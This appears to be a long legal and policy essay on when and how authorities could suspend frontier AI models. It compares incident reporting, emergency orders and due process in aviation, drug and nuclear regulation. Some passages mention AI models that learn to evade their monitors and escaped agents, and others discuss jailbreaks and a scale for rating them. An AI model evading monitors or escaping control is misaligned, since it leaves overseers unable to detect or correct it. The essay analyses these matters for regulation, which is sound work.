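The FAA's own program failed partly because pilots feared losing their licenses. According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), pilots' groups also distrusted the agency because they believed it had manipulated or left out data in an earlier study of near-collisions. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, recounts that the airline pilots' union told the FAA it could not receive the reports itself. In April 1976, NASA, which had no power over pilots' licenses, took over collecting the reports.

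In the original system, as Eisenbraun describes it, a pilot sent NASA a report within five days of an incident. NASA first checked whether the report involved a crime or an accident. It sent reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the accident investigators, with the pilot's name included and a copy to the FAA. For every other report, an analyst phoned the pilot if anything was unclear and then removed the names, ideally within 72 hours. The pilot got back a strip from the form as proof that they had reported, and NASA destroyed the original report after 45 days.

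In return for an incident report, the FAA waived disciplinary action against everyone involved. The waiver did not cover recklessness, gross negligence or willful misconduct, but the FAA could punish these only with evidence it obtained independently of the report.

The number of reports grew from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a paper from the engineering society SAE. Some led to repairs, including resurfacing a runway that became dangerously slick in the rain. This is good evidence that pilots will report to a body that can't punish them, but weaker evidence about immunity alone, because NASA's independence and the removal of names were introduced at the same time. The FAA still funds the system, NASA still runs it, and pilots who report still get limited immunity.

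A confidential reporting system like the one NASA runs for pilots would be harder to apply to frontier AI. The United States has many pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so removing a company's name from a report about 1,200 escaped agents would do little to hide its identity. An authority also has to know which model is dangerous in order to stop it. Confidential reporting would suit near misses better, particularly if individual engineers could report them as pilots do. Serious incidents could still go to the authority with the power to act, as NASA forwards accident reports.

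Existing AI laws mostly do not separate receiving incident reports from enforcement. The EU's AI Office and the Illinois attorney general can both act against the developers that report to them, and California's emergency office may pass the reports it receives to agencies that can.

### Can leniency protect dangerous conduct?

In 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, proposed ending the "blanket immunity," as he called it, that the agency had granted, because the agency believed it could not enforce its rules properly. Eisenbraun recounts that the president of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association called this "a blow against safety and a return to ignorance," and that Bond settled for a compromise. Bond's objection had merit, because the original waiver covered everyone involved in an incident, so one pilot's report could protect another who had broken the rules and reported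 nothing.

Leniency toward those who report incidents could do more harm in AI than in aviation. A pilot who misreads an altimeter may be more careful afterward, but a model that has learned to evade its monitors will keep evading them, possibly in thousands of copies at once, until the developer fixes it. A developer might also report a fault mainly to gain protection and then keep the model running. A prompt report should therefore reduce the penalty for an incident but never give the developer a right to keep deploying the model. The authority could waive a fine and still suspend the model until the developer repairs it.

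Deciding how to treat the worst incidents is harder. If a legislature excludes them from leniency, as the EPA did, developers will have the strongest reason to hide the incidents the authority most needs to know about. But a grossly careless company might escape punishment by confessing quickly if the legislature includes them. The aviation rule is a sensible compromise for punishment, since the FAA could still discipline a reckless pilot but had to find its own evidence. For AI, that evidence would have to come from victims, auditors, employees and logs, which also make it harder for a developer to conceal an incident.

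## What should trigger a suspension

A law can be lenient toward developers that report incidents, but it must still define when the authority may suspend a model. Legislators can choose among at least seven triggers. In general, the earlier a trigger lets the authority act, the more often the authority will suspend a model that would have done no harm.

| Trigger | What the authority must prove | How early it can act | How it tends to go wrong |
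|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that has occurred | The harm happened and the model contributed to it | After the first victims | Too late for a catastrophe; may blame the model for a customer's mistake |
| Imminent danger | Serious harm is likely enough before a hearing could finish | Before the harm, if there are signs | Rests on a forecast, which officials can get wrong or use as a pretext |
| Failed evaluation or crossed capability threshold | The test result, and that the test measures real danger | Possibly before release | Tests are unreliable, and a capable model may have good safeguards |
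| Broken safeguard | A required protection is not working | Usually before harm | One failure may not matter if other safeguards hold |
| Breach of a license condition | What the condition requires and what the developer did | Depends on the condition | Punishes technicalities; misses dangers that no condition covers |
| Misrepresentation | A statement was false or misleading and mattered to a decision | Whenever the truth comes out | Misses an honest developer with a dangerous model |
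| Refusal to cooperate | The authority made a lawful request and got no adequate answer | Within days of the request | The developer may have good grounds to object |

### Imminent danger in drug, aviation and nuclear law

American drug law lets the government suspend a drug's approval before a hearing if the drug is an "imminent hazard to the public health." Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Administrative Rulings and Decisions*, such a hazard exists when the evidence shows a significant threat to health that needs immediate correction and should not continue during a hearing. Such a hazard can exist before anyone is injured. The FDA's commissioner considers how many injuries to expect and how severe and lasting they would be.

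The government first used this power in July 1977, against the diabetes drug phenformin. Some patients who took it developed lactic acidosis, a buildup of acid in the blood that killed about half of them. Seven doctors and six patients went to court to keep the drug available, and the federal judge's ruling, *Forsham v. Califano* (Corcoran, 1977), summarizes the evidence. FDA staff estimated that phenformin was killing between 4 and 60 people a month, and the ordinary procedure for withdrawing it could have taken another six to twelve months.

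The Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare had considered five questions: how severe the harm could be before the ordinary procedure finished, how likely that harm was, what would happen to patients who lost the drug, whether the drug would probably come off the market anyway, and whether some other measure would protect the public. These questions would work for AI with little change. The question about patients would instead cover customers who depend on a model, such as hospitals or security teams.

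The doctors and patients argued that there was no emergency, because much of the data had long been available. Corcoran refused to limit the power to a crisis, and held it was enough that serious harm was substantially likely during the time the ordinary procedure would realistically take. On this reading of "imminent," a slower procedure gives the government a wider emergency power. Corcoran decided only that the Secretary's decision on phenformin had a rational basis, not that it was right. If the FRONTIER Act passes, courts will face a similar argument over what counts as an "imminent catastrophic risk."

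The standard in aviation is looser. The U.S. Code's *Regulations and orders* lets the head of the FAA issue an immediate order when he or she "is of the opinion that an emergency exists" that affects air safety and requires immediate action. A pilot can ask a judge to review this decision, but under the Code of Federal Regulations, the judge assumes the agency's factual allegations are true and considers only whether putting the order on hold would probably compromise safety. The agency does not seem to have used the power carelessly, at least in the 1990s. GAO found that over three-quarters of the cases that began with an emergency order in fiscal years 1990 to 1997 ended in a suspended or revoked certificate. Most of the accused had therefore probably done something wrong, but the figure does not show that each case was an emergency.

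Nuclear regulators have to prove more. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Orders* lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if a violation was willful. If the operator objects, the commission's staff must show "adequate evidence" rather than "mere suspicion." According to NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015), the staff need reliable and substantial evidence that the operator broke a requirement, and that the violation was either willful or risky enough to require immediate action. They do not have to show that this is more likely than not.

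The EU's AI Act also doesn't require proof that harm is coming. The European Commission can request safeguards if it has a serious and substantiated concern. This threshold protects developers from a hasty decision better than the FAA's standard does, but the Commission has to finish an evaluation before it can make the request.

Under any of these standards, an authority should judge separately how sure it is of the facts and how likely the harm is. Officials might be 95 percent sure that a model's filter has failed and still put the chance of a serious attack in the next two weeks at 2 percent. According to the FDA's estimates, phenformin killed at most 2 in every 1,000 users a year, but it had so many users that some deaths were almost certain. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model could be unlikely and still bad enough to justify stopping the model. A law should therefore require good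 evidence of the facts, but not that the harm be more likely than not.

### Failed tests and broken safeguards

Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, if a nuclear reactor exceeds one of its safety limits, the operator must shut it down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and wait for permission to restart. An instrument reading is enough to trigger the shutdown, so nobody has to estimate the probability of an accident first.

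A capability threshold for AI would copy this idea. For instance, a developer might have to withhold any model that scored above a certain level on a test of biological weapons knowledge. But a test score measures danger much less directly than a pressure gauge does. Better prompting can raise the same model's score, and a capable model may be fairly safe behind strong safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Fable launched with strong safeguards for general use, while only a small group of trusted partners got Mythos. A threshold based on raw ability would treat the two alike. That makes sense when deciding how well the developer must guard the weights, since a thief could remove the safeguards, but it is a poor reason to take Fable away from ordinary users.

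Testing a model together with its safeguards gives a closer estimate of the real risk, but the result is valid only until somebody finds a way around the safeguards.

A broken safeguard is easier to prove than a dangerous capability. Reactors have backup safety equipment, and the standard rules require all of it to work. As the NRC explains, when some of it fails or is out for maintenance, the operator has a set time to act and put the plant in a safe condition. An AI license could work the same way. If the system that monitors a model's users went down, the developer might get 24 hours to restore it before having to limit the service, or less if no other safeguard covered the same risk.

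This rule should apply only to the safeguards that every developer must have, and the license should list them. If the rule covered every safeguard a developer had installed, a cautious developer with ten would risk suspension more often than a careless one with two, and developers would have a reason not to add more.

### False statements and refusals

*The Public Health and Welfare*, a title of the U.S. Code, lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission revoke a nuclear license if the operator made a material false statement in its application, broke the terms of its license or violated the commission's rules. The commission can also revoke a license if new information would have justified refusing it in the first place. This last ground would be especially useful for AI, because people keep discovering new abilities in a model after its release. But it requires a standard for granting licenses,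 which the United States does not have for frontier models.

Drug law is stricter about dishonesty than about bad manufacturing. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority to withdraw approval of abbreviated drug applications*, the government must withdraw approval of a generic drug if the maker obtained it through bribery, fraud or a material false statement. The government may withdraw approval, but doesn't have to, if the maker has repeatedly failed to produce the drug properly and has put defective batches on sale.

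The NRC says it takes dishonesty so seriously because its whole program depends on companies communicating "with candor." A false form can't hurt anybody by itself, as a defective pill can, but an authority that can't trust a developer's data can't tell whether the model is safe. California's DMV had this problem with Cruise, so it cited misrepresentation as well as safety.

Requiring the authority to withdraw permission whenever a report contains a false statement would be a mistake for frontier AI, because it would deter developers from correcting their old reports. A suspension makes sense when the false statement leaves the authority unable to judge a serious risk, and a fine is enough in other cases. The suspension should end once somebody independent has checked the facts.

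Refusal to cooperate is often the easiest trigger to prove, as Italy's order against DeepSeek showed. However, refusing to provide information is different from providing everything and rejecting the government's conclusion, because only the first leaves the authority unable to judge the risk. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, the government asked Anthropic in June 2026 to fix a flaw in Fable's safeguards or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts both sides. If Sacks's account is accurate, Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger, and the government should have had to prove the danger.

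The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) recommends that the thresholds not depend on what companies volunteer, so that companies keep sharing information with CAISI, the government's testing body. This is hard to follow completely, because most evidence about a model comes from its developer. Triggers could instead rely on information that every developer must provide, so that a company gains nothing by volunteering less than its competitors.

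### The four violations in Anthropic's proposal

Under Anthropic's proposal for federal regulation, any of four violations would let the agency act against a developer:

- The developer has not completed and published the required risk reports, independent evaluations and system cards (documents describing a model's abilities and test results).
- The independent evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
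- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from the models as deployed, even with their safeguards. The harm must involve biological weapons, hacking, loss of control or automated research that makes one of these worse.

An official could establish most of the first three from documents and interviews. Only the fourth concerns danger, and it depends on what the developer or the evaluator found. Anthropic's list of optional safeguards against overreach includes a rule that the agency may act only on these violations, not "based on its own assessment of risk."

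This rule would make it harder for officials to use safety as a pretext for punishing a company they dislike. Developers would know in advance what could get a model suspended, and a judge could check whether it had happened. The June order illustrates the concern. Rozenshtein, a law professor, notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that the defense secretary, who had earlier cut off Anthropic's work with the Pentagon, celebrated the order. An agency with few technical staff might also judge risk worse than a good evaluator would.

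But suppose an evaluator clears a model, and a week later an intelligence agency learns that terrorists are using it to make a pathogen. None of the four violations has occurred, so the regulator could not act until the developer or an evaluator revised its assessment. ARI wants the government to keep the final authority to set and enforce standards, and to be able to act when private evaluators fail. It would allow a pause either for breaking a clear standard or for posing a substantial risk to public safety. The list also omits serious incidents. Under Anthropic's plan, a developer could face a civil penalty for not reporting one, but the incident itself would not be a ground for restricting the model.

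The rule may also restrain the agency less than it seems to. Officials would decide whether an evaluator was qualified and had enough access, so they could reject a favorable evaluation they disagreed with. Anthropic hopes that a government body will eventually be able to do the evaluations. If the agency that enforces the rule also did the evaluations, it could find a catastrophic risk itself and then treat that finding as a violation.

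A reasonable compromise would be to require one of the listed violations for ordinary orders but let the agency issue short emergency orders based on its own assessment, with written reasons. American railroad law has a similar time limit. Under the U.S. Code's *Emergency authority*, an emergency order lapses if a company challenges it and the review takes more than 30 days, unless the government confirms in writing that the emergency continues.

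The Atlantic Council also proposes a 30-day limit on AI suspensions, with renewal only on new evidence, and would require the government to send its written finding to Congress within 48 hours. However, the government would have to find "broad, ongoing harm," which is too strict because it could not suspend a model until the harm was widespread. The drug rule is better suited to catastrophic risks because it does not require anyone to have been injured.

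### Should a jailbreak be enough?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. The June order followed a report of one that worked on Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that a "narrow potential jailbreak" should not be enough to recall a model that hundreds of millions of people use. The company suspects that no developer can make a model resist every jailbreak, and said that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new frontier models.

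Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but it is sound up to a point. If every model has a jailbreak, a rule that any jailbreak justifies a suspension would let the government suspend any model it chose. A particular jailbreak could still be serious enough to justify one.

Anthropic separates jailbreaks by what they unlock. Its filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, to be on the safe side, and a minor jailbreak gets only those requests through. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behavior, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. In a draft scale for hacking-related jailbreaks, Anthropic goes further and scores each one on four questions:

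- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools that already exist?
- How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find out about it?

The scores produce a level from 0 to 4, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets a 0 regardless of its other scores. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they cannot lower it.

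Anthropic designed the scale to help developers and governments discuss jailbreaks in the same terms. An authority could attach a remedy to each level. It might give the developer a deadline to fix a level 2 jailbreak, restrict the affected uses at level 3, and suspend the model at level 4 if no narrower remedy would work.

The main difficulty is that people can score the same jailbreak very differently. Rozenshtein reports that Sacks described the June jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon." But Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who had seen the research report, said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Someone other than the developer or an official who wants the model offline should set the final score. CAISI is a plausible choice because it already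 tests frontier models and has no power of its own to restrict them.

The scale would also need changes for other dangers. Scoring how broadly a jailbreak works makes sense for hacking, because a hacker needs one that works repeatedly on different targets to do widespread damage. But with biological weapons, a single reliable answer could be enough for a catastrophe.

### Comparing a model with others already available

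The first question on Anthropic's scale compares a model with other tools, so the answer can change over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when supposedly no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would score 0, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

The argument for comparing a model with the alternatives is that suspending it prevents only the harm that attackers couldn't do by other means. After the June order, Anthropic tested the reported technique and found that weaker models could identify the same flaws.

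In the phenformin case, by contrast, doctors and patients objected that other drugs might be just as hazardous, and Corcoran answered that the government could act on one drug first. But phenformin harmed the people who took it, so withdrawing it saved lives whatever else was on sale. A hacker who loses access to one model can switch to another, so comparison with other products matters more for the misuse of AI than it did for phenformin. It matters much less when the danger comes from a model acting on its own, because one company's uncontrollable model doesn't become safer when a competitor releases another.

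A standard that only compared models with each other would also let the risk rise gradually. Suppose each new model helps attackers 10 percent more than the best one before it, and officials consider that difference too small to act on. After ten releases, the newest model would help attackers about 2.6 times as much as the original did, even though every release passed the comparison. The least careful developer would effectively set the standard for everyone else. An authority could prevent this by comparing every new model with the tools available on a fixed date.

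If several models have the same dangerous ability, the authority should consider restricting all of them. Anthropic's proposal would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards. In June, an administration official told Axios that the administration did not view other models as national security threats. Without a published standard, nobody outside the government could tell whether that view reflected a real difference between the models.

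### Weighing a full suspension against a partial one

Once a trigger has occurred, the authority must still decide how much of the deployment to stop. As an invented example, suppose officials fear that a flaw in a model's safeguards could lead to $20 billion of harm. A full 14-day suspension would remove all of the risk and cost developers and customers $700 million. A partial restriction, such as blocking hacking-related requests from unverified users, would remove 80 percent of the risk and cost $100 million.

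If p is the chance of the harm, the average net benefit in millions of dollars is:

Full suspension: 20,000p − 700

Partial restriction: 16,000p − 100

| Chance of harm | Full suspension | Partial restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$500 million | $60 million |
| 5% | $300 million | $700 million |
| 15% | $2.3 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 20% | $3.3 billion | $3.1 billion |

At a 1 percent chance of harm, only the partial restriction is worth its cost. At 5 percent, the full suspension is too, but the partial restriction is still better. A full suspension costs $600 million more than the partial restriction and removes the remaining $4 billion of possible harm, so the extra cost is justified only if the chance of harm is above 15 percent (600 ÷ 4,000). To justify a full suspension, an authority therefore has to show both that it would do more good than harm and why a narrower order would not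 be enough.

The answer depends heavily on both how well the partial restriction works and how large the harm could be. If the restriction removed only half of the harm, full suspension would be better whenever the chance of harm was above 6 percent. If the possible loss were $200 billion and everything else stayed the same, full suspension would be better at any chance above 1.5 percent.

Nobody can estimate these probabilities well for a new model. Two honest experts might put the chance of harm at 1 percent and 20 percent, which would lead to opposite decisions. The formula also treats money and lives as interchangeable and gives no extra weight to irreversible harm. If a model helps someone release a deadly pathogen, suspending it afterward won't bring back the people who died. That is a good reason to suspend at a lower probability than the formula implies, at least for a few days while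 officials learn more.

But a suspension can also do irreversible harm. Some patients depended on phenformin, and security teams may miss a flaw in a hospital's network because they have lost their best tool. The calculation also assumes that two weeks is long enough to fix the problem. If it isn't, the suspension only postpones the harm and is worth much less than its value in the table.

### Graduated enforcement

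Under graduated enforcement, an authority starts with a mild measure and moves to harsher ones if the developer doesn't fix the problem or the danger grows. It might first demand information, then set a deadline for a repair, impose a fine, and restrict some customers or uses before suspending the whole model and, as a last step, revoking permission to deploy it.

Even the phenformin order was partly graduated. It gave patients and doctors 90 days before general sales ended and set up limited distribution for the few patients for whom the drug's benefits outweighed its risks. The doctors and patients challenged both the delay and the limited distribution, but Corcoran held that the power to suspend a drug immediately implied the power to impose a milder suspension.

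The main reason to have mild measures is that an authority may never use a very harsh one. Congress gave the government the power to suspend drugs in 1962, and nobody used it for 15 years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted a shutdown order for Davis-Besse in 2001 but never issued it. The FAA, however, has regularly used its emergency orders. According to GAO, nearly 60 percent of the orders issued from 1990 to 1997 suspended or revoked a pilot's operating or medical certificate. Grounding one pilot inconveniences few other people, but shutting down a popular AI model would disrupt millions, and its developer knows that officials will hesitate to do it.

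This can make a harsh penalty a weaker deterrent than a mild one. If a developer expects a $700 million suspension in only 1 percent of serious violations, its expected cost is $7 million per violation. If the authority instead imposes a $100 million restriction half the time, the expected cost is $50 million. These numbers are invented too, but the effect occurs whenever officials are much more willing to use the milder measure.

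Graduated enforcement risks moving too slowly. A developer that earns a lot from a dangerous feature may pay the fines and keep the feature. If a model is helping with an attack, the authority should not have to send a warning letter first. The law should therefore let the authority skip steps when the danger is imminent or the developer has deliberately broken the rules. Nuclear orders can take effect immediately on roughly the same grounds.

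Partial measures also have to be technically possible. The June order barred only foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

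## Due process before and after a suspension

An authority with good grounds for a suspension must still give the developer a fair chance to contest it. In the United States, the Constitution and the statute the government uses determine whether that chance comes before or after the model goes offline. A nuclear operator can demand a hearing from the agency that shut down its plant. A developer subject to export controls, which the government used in June 2026, has no such right under the export statute, and courts can review the decision only on narrow grounds.

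### What a developer has to lose

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking anyone's life, liberty or property "without due process of law," and the Fourteenth applies the same rule to the states. A developer therefore has to show that the government took something the law protects. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a state university declined to renew a professor's one-year contract without giving a reason. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing, because he had hoped for a renewal but had no "legitimate claim of entitlement" to it.

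Under this test, a license that lasts as long as its holder follows the rules is property, and a pending application usually isn't. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, warn that a developer that has spent heavily on a model may claim an entitlement before the model is approved. They advise legislators to define when the entitlement begins and to have licenses lapse unless the developer renews them. Short licenses would spare the government some hearings, but they could also let officials shut out a developer they disliked by refusing to renew its license.

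Frontier developers in the United States currently hold no license that the government could revoke, so a developer forced offline would have to base a due process claim on the commercial value of its model, its contracts or its reputation. Courts protect a company's reputation if the government publicly disgraces the company and also takes away a legal right. A federal trial judge in California applied this rule in August 2026, after the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred it from defense contracts.

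### Suspending first and holding the hearing afterward

Once a protected interest is at stake, courts decide how much procedure the government owes by weighing three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976): how important the interest is, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake that better safeguards would prevent, and how much those safeguards would burden the government. In that case, the Supreme Court decided that a hearing after the payments stopped was enough for a man who had lost his disability benefits.

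For licenses, the hearing normally comes first. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's license after an accident without first considering whether the driver was likely to be liable. But three later cases allowed the government to act before a hearing:

- In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), Massachusetts suspended a driver's license for 90 days because he had refused a breath test. The Court approved, since a police officer had witnessed the refusal and the driver could get a hearing immediately afterward.
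- In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. The state could suspend him first, but it violated due process because it guaranteed no prompt hearing. He could have served the whole suspension before anyone heard his side.
- In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), a federal banking regulator suspended a bank president whom a grand jury had indicted. The Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days between his request for a hearing and a decision, partly because the grand jury had already examined the evidence independently.

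The government can suspend a permit first if it has reliable evidence and holds a hearing soon enough afterward to correct a mistake. A missing report or a switched-off monitoring system is a simple fact, much like a refused breath test. An official's estimate that a model could cause a catastrophe is much easier to get wrong, and unlike an indictment, it has not been reviewed by a grand jury.

For a hosted frontier model, the private interest is large. The developer loses revenue every day the model is suspended, and customers who switch to a competitor may not come back. Developers also release new models every few months, so the 90-day wait in *Mallen* could use up much of a model's commercial life.

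The risk of a mistake is also high, because officials may misunderstand the technology. In the supply-chain dispute, the Pentagon feared that Anthropic could disable or alter its model Claude during a military operation. The California judge found undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not do this to a model already deployed on the Pentagon's systems. One meeting before the decision could have cleared this up, so even a short, informal talk beforehand can be valuable.

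The government's interest in preventing a catastrophe is at least as strong as the developer's, but it does not always require an immediate shutdown. The developer of a hosted model can block the dangerous requests while the two sides talk, so officials could usually give it a confidential warning and a few hours to respond. They would have a stronger case for acting first if the developer was about to publish the weights, because nobody could undo the release. A delay of a few days would also do less harm in that case, since the public would not yet be relying on the model.

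Courts might require less than this. Mark and Scher expect courts to let the government terminate a model's license before a full hearing in a real emergency, as they have let officials seize diseased food. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's due process claim over the supply-chain exclusion because the Pentagon had promptly told the company its reasons and then let it respond. The statute behind that exclusion normally requires notice and a chance to respond beforehand, but officials can postpone both for an urgent national security interest.

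The California judge had ruled for Anthropic a month earlier, finding no urgency that excused the lack of notice. That case covered broader actions, including a presidential order to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Neither ruling settles what the government owes a developer whose model it takes away from the public, because both concerned whom the government and its contractors buy from. The D.C. Circuit's decision was not unanimous, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October.

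### A written warning and time to comply

The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, gives license holders more protection than the Constitution requires. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a license, it must give the holder written notice of the facts that may justify doing so, and a chance to show that it is complying or to start complying. The agency can skip both steps if the violation was willful or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise."

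This rule suits many AI violations. A developer whose monitoring had failed would get a letter with a deadline and could avoid suspension by repairing the monitoring in time. But every suspension of a frontier model will involve public safety in some way, so the safety exception could eliminate the warning requirement altogether. A court should therefore ask whether safety required the agency to act without a warning.

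The act also limits an agency's ability to end a license by letting it expire. If the holder applies for renewal on time, a license for a continuing activity stays valid until the agency decides on the application.

The act counts any form of agency permission as a license, but a company that never needed permission has no license to withdraw. A licensed developer would therefore have procedural rights that today's unlicensed developers lack. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that might be expected to oppose licensing, calls the current informal system "essentially undisputable" and "somehow worse than a formal licensing process." Cato is right at least about procedure, because a company that is informally asked to wait has little to appeal.

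### How far export controls escape review

Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from these protections. Under the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure*, the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment, hearings and licenses do not apply to them. Its provisions on judicial review, which normally let a judge overturn a decision that is arbitrary or lacks evidence, do not apply either. Civil penalties are an exception, and the government must offer a formal hearing for them. A developer facing a fine for defying an export order would therefore get more procedure than one that obeyed.

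No other agency has to review the decision either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the June order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

A developer can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, or that the department exceeded the power Congress gave it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the second argument. For a customer inside the United States, the department has to show that the developer "released" technology to a foreign national. The essay points out that a customer never sees a hosted model's weights, architecture or source code, and that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The June order also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and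 China, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country.

The department could answer that access to a model does give away the technology, because foreign competitors can train a copy on the model's replies, a technique called distillation. According to the essay, this is unconvincing because the rules do not count showing someone a finished program as a release, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

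The essay's reading of the regulations is the better one, but a company using it could still lose. Without the Administrative Procedure Act to rely on, a company generally has to show that the government clearly exceeded its powers. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared this kind of claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in football. Legion Legaltech, which sued over the June order on 23 June, makes the argument about releases. It also raises Fable's status as "informational materials," which a separate sanctions law protects.

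### Emergency hearings in aviation and nuclear power

Two older industries, aviation and nuclear, show how an agency can act immediately and still give the other side a quick hearing. The FAA normally has to explain its charges and hear the certificate holder before it acts. In an emergency it must still explain the charges but can act before hearing the holder, who can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency. The aviation deadlines come from the U.S. Code's *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates* (2020) and the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*, and those for nuclear operators come from the Code of Federal Regulations.

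| Step | Aviation | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | Takes effect at once; the holder surrenders the certificate | Takes effect at once, with written reasons |
| Challenge to the immediate effect | Within 48 hours of receiving the order | With the operator's sworn answer, due within 20 days, or sooner |
| Agency's reply to that challenge | Within the five-day review | Within 5 days |
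| Ruling on the immediate effect | Within 5 days of the request | "Expeditiously," with no fixed limit |
| Request for a full hearing | Within 10 days | Within 20 days |
| Full hearing | Within 30 days, unless the holder waives the limit | "Expeditiously," but the presiding officer can delay it for good cause |
| Final decision | Within 60 days of the appeal | No fixed limit |

Pilots got the five-day review only in 2000. Until then, an emergency order stayed in force while the board considered the whole case, which could take 60 days. AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”* lists pilots' unions and airline associations among the many groups that supported the change. The review is a limited check because in some cases pilots cannot request it, and those who dispute the facts have to wait for the full hearing. At that hearing, both sides can present evidence and cross-examine witnesses, and the board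 is not bound by the FAA's findings.

The nuclear procedure tests the evidence earlier but protects the operator less in other ways. The operator has to present its own evidence first, and the presiding officer cannot put the order on hold in the meantime. Even if the operator wins, the order stays in force until the commission has considered the ruling, so the agency that issued the order also decides whether to lift it.

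An AI procedure could combine the deadlines and independent board used in aviation with the adequate-evidence test used in nuclear regulation. The board would need technical staff, because an AI case would probably be harder than a pilot's, which typically takes a day or two to hear.

### The right to be heard in the EU

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to a hearing before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would harm them. They can also see their file, and the institution must give reasons for its decision. Under the AI Act, which borrows the rule from EU product-safety law, the Commission must normally give the developer of a general-purpose model at least 10 working days to respond before taking a measure against it.

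The Commission can act without first hearing the developer if the matter is too urgent, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. EU law guarantees more time before an ordinary measure than American law does, but aviation law sets much firmer deadlines than EU law after an emergency measure. A developer can also ask the EU's General Court to annul a binding decision. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court's president suspends it.

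### Is blocking a release a prior restraint?

American courts presume that a prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before it occurs, violates the First Amendment. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as requiring the government to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A federal judge blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

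Whether the First Amendment protects a frontier model depends on which part of the model the government restricts. Mark and Scher think it probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them and discuss them with each other, but probably not weights, which are instructions to a machine that no human reads as a message. They expect courts to protect a model's outputs as the user's speech, but not as the model's. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these questions.

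They conclude that a law requiring approval before a developer publishes weights or opens a hosted service would be an "administrative" prior restraint, like a city's permit for a march. Courts accept such a system if it has clear standards, quick decisions, access to a judge and a rule that the government must justify a refusal. A system with unpublished criteria would not have clear standards. These safeguards would not be necessary if a court decided that the law regulated only the time, place and manner of speech, whatever its content.

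Others would give models less protection or more. Peter Salib, a law professor whom Mark and Scher cite, argues that AI outputs are not protected speech, which would give regulators much more freedom to act. The law professor Eugene Volokh, by contrast, emphasizes the rights of listeners, since the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive even foreign propaganda. Critics could also object that a language model's function is to produce language, so a safety test is a test of which language is allowed. Training a model to pass the test may also change its answers on unrelated subjects.

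Mark and Scher reply that tests for dangerous conduct are different from censorship, such as DeepSeek's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. They concede that the line is hard to draw, and that filters for biological weapons would probably restrict speech by content. Such a restriction must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They think the government could meet this standard, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without requiring proof of an imminent attack.

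A full suspension is hardest to defend on narrow tailoring, because shutting down a general-purpose model that can write attack code also stops people from using it to write letters and essays. An order that blocked only hacking requests would be much easier to defend. A developer's speech claim is therefore unlikely to defeat every suspension, but it could force the government to explain why a narrower one would not work.

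### Secret evidence

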